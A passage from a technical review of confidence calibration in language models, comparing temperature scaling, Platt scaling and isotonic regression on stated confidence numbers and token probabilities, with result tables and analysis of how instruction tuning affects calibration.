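| Film reviews | 0.037 → 0.031 (T = 1.12) | 0.052 → 0.010 (T = 0.64) | 0.034 → 0.018 (T = 1.39) |
| Emotions | 0.071 → 0.033 (T = 1.26) | 0.078 → 0.039 (T = 0.83) | 0.169 → 0.049 (T = 1.75) |
| Voice commands | 0.145 → 0.072 (T = 1.53) | 0.111 → 0.078 (T = 1.67) | 0.153 → 0.100 (T = 1.65) |

The ECE fell in all nine cases. Two of the temperatures for Claude 3 Sonnet are below 1, so in those cases the correction made its stated probabilities more extreme.

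### Why the incorrect route sometimes scored better

Wang and colleagues also fitted a temperature incorrectly, directly on the stated probabilities. On the texts for which all three models had given usable replies, this method had a lower ECE than the correct one in five of the nine cases. Its average ECE was 0.033 against 0.045 for Claude 2 and 0.026 against 0.041 for Claude 3 Sonnet, but slightly higher for Mixtral, at 0.059 against 0.056. Its log loss was lower in all nine cases.

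They reply that a lower score does not make this procedure correct. The extra softmax flattens the probabilities, so the fitted temperature has to be very small, between 0.16 and 0.37, to sharpen them again. A temperature below 1 normally indicates underconfidence, but most of these stated probabilities were overconfident.

This reply shows that one can't read the temperature from the incorrect route as a measure of overconfidence. It doesn't show that the corrected probabilities are worse. With two options, the incorrect route computes

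q = sigmoid((2p − 1) / T),

which is Platt scaling on the probability itself, with a slope of 2/T and an intercept of −1/T. It is a usable curve with a different shape. For Claude 2 on film reviews, the incorrect route has a T of 0.30. It changes 0.90 to 0.94 and can never exceed 0.97. The correct route, with a T of 1.12, changes 0.90 to 0.88 and 0.99 to 0.98.

The upper limit probably explains much of the advantage in log loss. When a model states 0.00 for an option, Wang and colleagues' code adds 0.000000001 before taking the logarithm. Suppose Claude 2 puts all its probability on one of the 60 voice commands and another one is right. With the correct route and a T of 1.53, the log loss for that case is 13.5. With the incorrect route and a T of 0.17, it is only 6.0, because the output can't get close to zero. Adding 0.001 instead would reduce the correct route's loss to about 5 at the same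 T. The comparison may therefore reflect the treatment of zeros more than the difference between the two routes.

The correct route still has the advantage that a temperature of 1 leaves well-calibrated numbers alone. No temperature does this on the incorrect route.

### When no temperature works

Converting stated numbers to log-odds removes the double softmax, but temperature scaling still cannot calibrate a model whose stated numbers are all above 50% while its accuracy is below 50%. Shen gives a short proof for the one-score form.

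1. Let every stated confidence c be above 1/2. Its log-odds are then positive.
2. Dividing a positive number by a positive T leaves it positive, so every corrected confidence q = sigmoid(log-odds(c)/T) is also above 1/2, and so is the average.
3. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. It adds up the absolute gaps in the bins, whereas in the overall gap positive and negative differences can cancel.
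4. Therefore

ECE ≥ average q − accuracy > 1/2 − accuracy.

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.90 for every answer and is right 30% of the time. Its ECE is 0.60. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.75 and the ECE to 0.45. At a temperature of 10 they are 0.55 and 0.25, and at 100 they are 0.505 and 0.205. The ECE stays above 0.20 at any temperature because the confidence stays above 0.5.

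Platt scaling solves this with its intercept. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −3.04, the corrected log-odds are 2.20 − 3.04 = −0.84, which is a probability of 30%. A slope of 0 and an intercept of −0.85 would give the same result, as would many other pairs. When a model always states the same number, the data can't determine how to correct any other number.

The proof does not apply if the model states a probability for every option, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Very high temperatures then push the probability of each of K options towards 1/K instead of 1/2. If a model gives its chosen answer 0.90 and divides the remaining 0.10 equally among three others, a temperature of about 13 lowers the 0.90 to 0.30. Asking for the full distribution therefore lets temperature scaling match accuracies below one half, but it takes more tokens and requires knowing the options in advance.

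### Eleven small models

Small models often meet the conditions of the proof. Shen tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. One prompt asked for both the answer's letter and a whole-number confidence. Shen fitted each map to 200 questions and tested it on another 1,271 from ARC and 617 from TruthfulQA.

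In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right answer was the first option in all 817 questions. A model that tended to choose "A" would therefore have looked accurate, and the maps would have been fitted to misleading outcomes. Shen shuffled the options before fitting the maps, after which always choosing the first one gave an accuracy of 24.8%.

The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and data set. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with model size. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of the ARC questions correctly, about the same as random guessing, and had an ECE of 0.687.

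In eight of the 22 combinations, the search for the best temperature stopped at its upper limit of 100. The table shows these eight, with the lower bound from the proof.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Bound | Raw ECE | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ARC | 0.337 | 0.163 | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.276 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
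| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.412 | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.071 |
| Llama3.2-1B | ARC | 0.264 | 0.236 | 0.546 | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Llama3.2-1B | TruthfulQA | 0.248 | 0.252 | 0.539 | 0.254 | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| Llama3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 0.416 | 0.084 | 0.425 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Gemma3-1B | ARC | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Gemma3-1B | TruthfulQA | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.675 | 0.278 | 0.088 | 0.053 |

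Shen writes that all eight results lie within one percentage point of the bound, but the table shows this for only five. The other three are 1.5 to 3.0 points above it, which may be due to stated confidences of 100%. If 100% is replaced with 0.999999, a T of 100 lowers that confidence only to 0.53, so a model that often states 100% would stay a few points above the bound.

Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 combinations, tied in one and lost in six. It lost by at most 0.019, while its largest gain was 0.232. Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every combination except Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, although Shen claims they improved it everywhere. That combination was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.023, and all three maps made it slightly worse. With a calibration set of only 200 questions, noise in the fit can easily outweigh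 an error that small.

The best temperature depended on the model and the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, and for Gemma3-4B it was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 combinations of model and data set where the search found a temperature below the limit, the average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature, 0.155 with a separate temperature for each data set, and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each combination.

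Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression had a clear advantage in ECE. Isotonic regression had the lower ECE in 12 combinations, Platt scaling in seven, and they tied in three. Shen preferred Platt scaling because it keeps all the stated values distinct, whereas isotonic regression merged most of them. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, the Platt map changed a stated 100% to 0.94 and a stated 90% to 0.70. A user who accepts only answers above 0.80 would therefore accept answers stated at 100% and review those stated at 90%.

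### Four maps on the same stated numbers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared all four maps on stated numbers from two 3-billion-parameter models. Each model answered a question and then, in a second turn, stated its confidence from 0 to 99, a scale that avoids infinite log-odds at 100. The questions came from PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame; NQOpen, which consists of questions people typed into Google; and MMLU. The researchers fitted each map to half the answers and measured the ECE on the other half.

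| Model | Questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |

Temperature scaling fails where Shen's proof suggests it would. Both models answered only about 20% of the NQOpen questions correctly, which puts the bound near 0.30 if all the stated numbers are above 50%. Qwen's result was very close to that bound, at 0.304. On MMLU, where the raw overconfidence was much smaller, temperature scaling did as well as Platt scaling.

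The poor results for isotonic regression and histogram binning are harder to explain. Both methods can overfit, but PopQA has 14,267 questions, so each half contains more than 7,000. If these were spread evenly over ten bins, chance differences between the halves would produce an ECE of only about 0.02, but binning gave 0.147. On MMLU, which is about as large, binning made calibration worse than no correction. Only Qwen's ECE of 0.033 on the smaller NQOpen set is about what chance would produce.

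Rarely used numbers can't explain the gap either. If a model states 35% only three times, its corrected value for 35% may be far off, but three answers barely affect the ECE. A difference in difficulty between the two halves would also have hurt Platt scaling, which matches average confidence to accuracy on the fitted half, but Platt scaling reached 0.008 on PopQA.

One possible cause is the bin boundaries. Because stated numbers cluster at round values, many fall exactly on the boundary between two bins of equal width. If the code that fits the map puts 0.90 in the upper bin and the code that applies it uses the lower one, a large share of the answers will get the accuracy of the wrong bin. This is a guess, since Zhao and colleagues do not discuss the reason. It also would not explain the results for isotonic regression, which has no fixed bins.

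Other comparisons suggest that Platt scaling does not generally have such a large advantage. Isotonic regression did as well as Platt scaling in Shen's study, with far fewer calibration questions. When Lin and colleagues, who used token probabilities to judge code revisions, replaced Platt scaling with histogram binning or isotonic regression, the ECE changed by only 0.01 to 0.03 and the Brier score by 0.01. They found temperature scaling generally ineffective and see little reason to restrict the fit to one parameter.

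*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the four maps on confidence expressed in words such as "probably" or "I believe". Three of the five language models in the study also rated how confident each answer sounded. The ratings formed a distribution, and the maps corrected its mean. Averaged over all five models and three sets of questions, the calibration error fell from 0.280 to 0.109 with Platt scaling, 0.110 with histogram binning, 0.114 with isotonic regression and 0.127 with temperature scaling. The first three are practically equal. These errors are not directly comparable with the ECEs in the table, because Yeh and colleagues used a version of the measure for whole distributions and left the spread of the ratings uncorrected.

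Platt scaling is therefore a sensible first choice for stated numbers, mainly because it has an intercept and keeps different numbers distinct. Zhao and colleagues' results are weak evidence that histogram binning or isotonic regression would do badly elsewhere, but a good reason to check a fitted map on held-out answers before using it. A correctly fitted map should not leave an ECE of 0.15 on thousands of answers from the same source.

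### Isotonic regression on larger models

Two other papers applied isotonic regression to stated numbers. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that most models answer badly. They fitted the regression to 1,000 questions and tested it on another 1,000.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 |
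| GPT-oss-120B | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 |

The behavioral alignment score (BAS) measures how useful the confidence is to someone who can either accept an answer or ignore it. This person accepts answers with a confidence of at least t, gains 1 for each right answer accepted and loses t/(1−t) for each wrong one. Averaging over all values of t between 0 and 1 gives

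s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one,

where s is the confidence. Ignoring every answer scores zero. A wrong answer at 0.9999, the highest confidence that Wu and colleagues allow in the formula, scores −8.2, which is why the raw numbers do so badly.

Isotonic regression removed nearly all the calibration error, but the BAS only rose to about zero. After the correction, using the stated numbers is no longer harmful, but it is hardly better than ignoring the model. Part of the reason is that these models were right on few of the questions. One can check how much the stated numbers add by giving every answer a confidence equal to the accuracy p, which scores

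p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Llama-3.3-70B was right 19.4% of the time in the main experiment, so this constant would score 0.020. The corrected numbers scored 0.024, with an uncertainty of 0.007. For Phi-4, which was right 8.5% of the time, both scores are 0.004. The map captured how often the models were right, but the differences between their stated numbers added almost nothing.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that they would solve a question, before they answered it. They compared this probability with the share of right answers among 100 samples, using the mean squared difference, a version of the Brier score. Isotonic regression lowered this score in 20 of 21 combinations of three models and seven data sets. The exception was gpt-oss-20b on MATH, a set of competition problems, where an already very low score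 rose from 0.019 to 0.022.

The gains were largest where the raw numbers were worst. Qwen3-8B scored 0.467 on a checked version of SimpleQA, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers between 0 and 1. Isotonic regression reduced this to 0.027. On TriviaQA, which has easier factual questions, it reduced the score only from 0.246 to 0.166. A model that can answer hardly any of the questions can score well by giving low confidence on all of them, but a model that can answer some of them has to tell which ones it can answer.

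### How a low ECE can coexist with a chance-level AUROC

Suppose a model states 90% or 95% seemingly at random and is right 30% of the time in both cases. The best Platt map then has a slope of about zero and an intercept of −0.85, the log-odds of 0.30. Every answer gets a corrected confidence of 30%, so the ECE is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. On a finite calibration set, the slope will usually be slightly above or below zero, so the corrected values will differ a little but stay close to 30%.

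Many of Shen's models come close to this. Qwen2.5-0.5B had an ECE of 0.022 on ARC after Platt scaling and an AUROC of 0.522. For Llama3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, the values were 0.036 and 0.468. The largest models reached AUROCs of only about 0.63 to 0.66. High accuracy didn't ensure good ranking either. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, so a user could learn almost nothing from its stated numbers about which 10.8% of answers were wrong.

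Confidence expressed in words can have the same weakness. Yeh and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 0.538 on MMLU, 0.497 on the reading test SQuAD 2.0, and 0.616 on TruthfulQA.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests one reason why stated numbers discriminate so poorly between right and wrong answers. They took questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answer in the conversation with another, and had the model rate the new answer as its own. They measured confidence as the average logit of several high numbers minus that of several low ones. This difference fell by 8.5 when the new answer was right, by 7.7 when it was wrong but plausible, and by 8.7 when it was unrelated to the question. The model lost confidence in answers it hadn't chosen, whether or not they were right. Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which inserting the right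 answer lowered confidence, which partly explains the size of the first drop, so the similar drops for wrong answers are more informative.

They also reduced overconfidence by changing the activations of ten components inside the model while it stated its number. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, replacing these activations with fixed averages gave the lowest ECE, 0.018, and a Brier score of 0.161. A milder change, subtracting only part of an "overconfidence" direction, gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146, so choosing the method by ECE would have given less accurate probabilities.

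As with token probabilities, the low ECE comes only from the base rate if the Brier score after recalibration is no better than accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score of a constant confidence equal to the accuracy. In that case, a different recalibration map won't help much. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) therefore addresses ranking through training, using reinforcement learning to make a model state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. This requires access to the model's weights, so someone who can only call the model through an API needs another signal besides the single stated number.

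## Which signal is better calibrated after instruction tuning

Since 2023, several research groups have switched from token probabilities to stated numbers to measure confidence in instruction-tuned models. The argument for switching depends on three claims.

1. Instruction tuning damages the calibration of token probabilities.
2. Stated numbers escape this damage.
3. Recalibrating both signals does not remove the advantage of the stated numbers.

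If all three were true, a user would have little reason to collect token probabilities from a tuned model, even through an API that returns them. Instruction tuning does worsen the calibration of token probabilities for most models on multiple-choice tests. Whether stated numbers are better calibrated depends heavily on the comparison method, and there is little evidence that they remain better after good recalibration.

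### What tuning does to token probabilities

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, using the probability of the option letter as the confidence. They ran each tuned model with the base model's plain prompt and again with its own chat template, the markup that separates user and assistant turns. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

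| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.628 → 0.691 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.740 → 0.793 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.677 → 0.730 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.814 → 0.832 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.495 → 0.581 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
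| Gemma 3 27B | 0.730 → 0.745 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning raised expected calibration error by 0.131 on average, and the chat template added another 0.027. Accuracy rose in every model, but confidence rose more.

The paper describes these as Brier scores over all four options, but the values are only consistent with scoring the chosen answer. With the template, Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416. This is close to its error rate of 0.419, which would be its score on the chosen answers if it gave each one a probability of 1. A model with that accuracy could not score above 0.36 over all four options.

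Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) found a similar result in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* They tested three pairs of base and tuned models on three multiple-choice sets, and the ECE of the token probabilities was higher after tuning in all nine cases.

The main evidence that tuning can instead improve calibration comes from *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, where it did so in three of eight pairs. The ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama-3.1-8B. Proskurina and colleagues also tested the last two pairs and found that tuning worsened calibration in both. On MMLU, for example, the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.044 to 0.213.

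The difference probably comes from the confidence score. In the intent study, the models wrote one of 60 labels as free text for each of 500 voice commands. The confidence was the probability of the whole string, without renormalizing over the labels. A base model may split its probability between several ways of writing the same label, which makes this score too low. Tuning teaches a model to stick to the requested format, so it could raise the score towards the accuracy. The study did not test this explanation.

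Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that many tuned models put nearly all the token probability on one option for every question. The Mistral models were an exception, although Proskurina and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's ECE on MMLU rose from 0.012 to 0.223.

Results for models that reason before answering varied by developer. The token probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral collapsed onto one option because their reasoning reached an answer early. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out and were calibrated about as well as those of the base models, or better. But in the mathematical tests by Ma and colleagues, the answer tokens of a reasoning version of Qwen3 had probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer was right.

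### Which stage of tuning does the damage

Researchers disagree about which stage of training is responsible. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame training on human preferences. This training shows the model a preferred and a rejected response, and the model tends to favour the preferred one more strongly than people do:

π(preferred) / (π(preferred) + π(rejected)) > share of people who prefer it,

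where π is the model's probability for a response. If 70% of people prefer a response, for example, the trained model might give it 99% of the probability the pair shares. Xiao and colleagues argue that this habit, known as preference collapse, carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly everything on one letter whether or not it is right.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined the training stages of LLaMA-7B separately and reached a different conclusion. Training on examples of instructions and responses made calibration worse, especially when another model had written the examples. Later training on human preferences did little further harm. Updating only a small set of added parameters limited the damage.

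The two accounts are compatible if both stages can harm calibration and the amount of harm depends on the training recipe. LLaMA-7B is an early model, and developers now train much more intensively on preferences and other rewards. Most comparisons can't separate the effects of the two stages because they test only the base model and the final model.

### Repairing the model

Someone with access to the weights can also try to restore calibration by further training. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers to teach them more about the subject. They then measured ECE on 2,000 new questions from the same sources and on 2,000 school science questions from ARC-Challenge.

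| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning improved calibration more than temperature scaling did on all four models when the test questions came from the same sources as the training questions. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the four, with a tiny fraction of the compute. Xiao and colleagues chose models with notably poor calibration, so the gains would probably be smaller on other models.

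They also describe a threshold, which is the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below it can in theory become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but a model above it must have some calibration error. A more intensive version of their training, which also taught the models to predict the text of the questions, raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B from 0.623 to 0.834 but left an ECE of 0.090. When they trained on the calibration term alone, the model drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

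Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) tried a more targeted fix in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They found directions in a model's activations that separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones, then fine-tuned the model while penalizing changes outside those directions. For Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that often have more than one reading, smoothed ECE fell from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning alone lowered it to 0.127, and a score for how useful the confidence is in decisions was almost the same for both methods (0.778 and 0.777). Most of the benefit therefore came from training on questions with known answers.

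### The 2023 case for stated numbers

The best-known evidence for stated numbers comes from Tian and colleagues. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The models wrote short free-text answers, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

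| Questions | Signal | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Brier score after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | "Label probability" | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.077 |
| | Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.084 |
| | Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.081 |
| SciQ | "Label probability" | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| | Stated, one guess | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.165 |
| | Stated, four guesses | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.185 |
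| TruthfulQA | "Label probability" | 0.445 | 0.334 | 0.362 |
| | Stated, one guess | 0.350 | 0.156 | 0.227 |
| | Stated, four guesses | 0.198 | 0.144 | 0.245 |

The stated numbers had the lower ECE on all three sets, before and after temperature scaling. For the scaled results, Tian and colleagues split each set into five parts, fitted the temperature on one, measured the error on the other four, and repeated this for each part.

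However, the "label probability" in the table is a sampled frequency, not a token probability, because the APIs for most of these models did not return token probabilities. Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. Unlike the probability of a single string, this measure counts different wordings of an answer together, which is an advantage. But ten samples give only a coarse estimate. If a model would give the same answer 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree in 60% of cases, and the recorded confidence will be 1.

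Temperature scaling leaves a confidence of exactly 1 unchanged unless it is first lowered slightly, because its log-odds are infinite. This may explain why scaling helped the sampled frequencies much less than the stated numbers. Tian and colleagues also estimated P(True) from samples for GPT-3.5, and scaling hardly changed its ECE, from 0.312 to 0.309 on SciQ and from 0.470 to 0.471 on TruthfulQA.

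More samples might not have helped much, since the researchers tried 20 instead of ten with GPT-3.5 and saw no meaningful improvement. But a nearly certain model will often give 20 identical answers too, and Platt scaling or isotonic regression could have lowered the confidence of all the unanimous answers together. The study therefore shows that stated numbers were better calibrated than sampled frequencies in five models from 2023, but not that they were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities or well-corrected frequencies.

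### Newer tests of the same claim

In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared stated numbers with P(True) read directly from the logits. For every MMLU question, they presented each of the four options as the model's own answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. They collected P(True), a percentage, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows the ECE of each base model and of its tuned version with the chat template.

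| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 → 0.233 | 0.348 → 0.513 | 0.316 → 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 → 0.113 | 0.173 → 0.414 | 0.275 → 0.451 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 → 0.214 | 0.454 → 0.654 | 0.412 → 0.545 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 → 0.194 | 0.404 → 0.676 | 0.359 → 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 → 0.655 | 0.456 → 0.713 | 0.345 → 0.548 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 → 0.318 | 0.521 → 0.677 | 0.336 → 0.456 |

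Stated confidence also became less well calibrated after instruction tuning in all six models, and P(True) had a lower ECE than the stated percentage in every tuned model.

These errors are so large partly because three quarters of the answers the models had to judge were wrong. A model that says 90% to everything has an ECE of 0.65 on this test. If the same model answers 70% of questions correctly, scoring only its chosen answers gives an ECE of 0.20. A model that agrees with whatever answer it sees therefore scores very badly on this test, but that weakness matters less when users see only the answers the model would choose.

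The choice of test can even change which of two signals looks better calibrated. Suppose the same model's P(True) is 0.95 for its chosen answer and 0.10 for each of the other three. At 70% accuracy, each rejected option is right 10% of the time, so the 0.10 scores are perfectly calibrated. Over all four options, P(True) has an ECE of 0.06, far better than the 0.65 for the stated numbers. On the chosen answers alone, its ECE is 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.20 for the stated numbers.

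Proskurina and colleagues scored only the chosen answer, so their comparison is closer to ordinary use. The models first picked an option by token probability and then stated how likely it was to be right. Each entry in the table gives the base model's result, followed by the tuned model's.

| Model | Questions | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated number | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
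|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.353 → 0.228 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.81 → 0.82 |
| | MMLU | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 0.016 → 0.127 | 0.591 → 0.470 | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.85 → 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.108 → 0.119 | 0.77 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.83 |
| | MMLU | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 | 0.85 → 0.92 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
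| | CommonsenseQA | 0.051 → 0.152 | 0.249 → 0.276 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.57 → 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 | 0.49 → 0.90 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| | MMLU | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 0.077 → 0.115 | 0.240 → 0.159 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.76 |

Here tuning lowered the ECE of the stated numbers in six of nine cases, which gives the second claim some support. This was mostly because tuning raised stated confidence in every case, which helped when the base model had been underconfident. But on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence went from 16 percentage points below its accuracy to 23 points above it.

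Tuning narrowed the gap between the two signals, but the tuned models' token probabilities still had lower ECE than their stated numbers in eight of the nine cases and tied in the ninth.

### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

Some of the overconfidence depends on whether the answer appears in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the same answers in both positions. On MMLU, putting the answer in the model's reply raised the model's average confidence by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. The ECE rose by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261, respectively.

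GPT-5.2 showed the same bias. Its ECE was 0.077 higher for P(True) and 0.087 higher for percentages when the answer appeared as its own. The bias also appeared on mathematical problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers.

In the main experiment, the models had not chosen most of these "own" answers, because the researchers inserted all four options in turn. The effect must therefore come partly from the position of the answer or the wording of the question, which said "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The four confidences for each question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their sum averaged 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

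Moving the answer into the user's message is easy and works through any API that accepts a conversation, but whether it adds information is less clear. If it lowers confidence by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, a Platt map with a suitable intercept could do the same job. In the plotted results, many wrong answers received a confidence near zero when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's own. The ranking may therefore improve as well, but the study reports no AUROC to confirm this.

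### What remains after recalibration

Nikas and colleagues ran the most direct test of the third claim. They applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression to both signals from seven tuned models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B. The token signal was the renormalized probability of the chosen letter on MMLU and TruthfulQA, and the length-normalized probability of the written answer on AmbigQA. For the stated signal, the models gave an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 without explaining their reasoning.

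Before correction, the stated numbers were far less well calibrated than the token probabilities, which contradicts the claim that stated numbers start with an advantage. The maps greatly reduced the calibration error of the token probabilities. The authors plotted corrected results for both signals but did not say which was better, so the study leaves open which to prefer once a good map has corrected both.

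One scoring rule put the stated numbers at a disadvantage. When a reply lacked a valid answer or a valid number, Nikas and colleagues counted it as a wrong answer with 100% confidence, whereas a deployed system could ask again. If 5% of replies were unusable, this rule alone could add up to 0.05 to the calibration error. It would also distort the fitted map, lowering the corrected value for every genuine 100% because of replies that contained no confidence.

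The older data from Tian and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two signals after correction. The table counts the results across their five models and three question sets, using the stated number from the prompt that asks for one guess.

| Measure | Stated number better | Sampled frequency better |
|---|---|---|
| ECE before scaling | 12 | 3 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 15 | 0 |
| Brier score after temperature scaling | 10 | 5 |
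| Accuracy of the most confident answers | 8 | 7 |

The last row uses a ranking measure, which is the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible share of answers kept. Stated numbers win every comparison on ECE but have almost no advantage on ranking, where half of their eight wins come from TruthfulQA. The measures conflict most clearly for Claude 1 on SciQ after scaling, where its stated numbers had the lower ECE (0.103 against 0.149) but the worse Brier score (0.247 against 0.195). The ranking measure also rewards accuracy, which may have favoured the sampled frequencies, since the most common of ten answers is likely to be right more often than a single answer.

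### Why ranking decides between corrected signals

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. After correction, one signal gives half the answers a confidence of 0.80 and the other half 0.60. Another gives half 0.95 and the other half 0.45. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their ECE is zero.

| Corrected confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors among the 500 least confident answers |
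|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or 0.60 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 | 200 of 300 |
| 0.95 or 0.45 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 275 of 300 |

Someone who can check 500 answers would find 75 more errors with the second signal than with the first. Recalibrating the first signal with a strictly increasing map cannot remove this difference. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), raising the temperature on Gemma-31B's "Yes" and "No" probabilities reduced its calibration error on questions about cause and effect but barely changed its AUROC.

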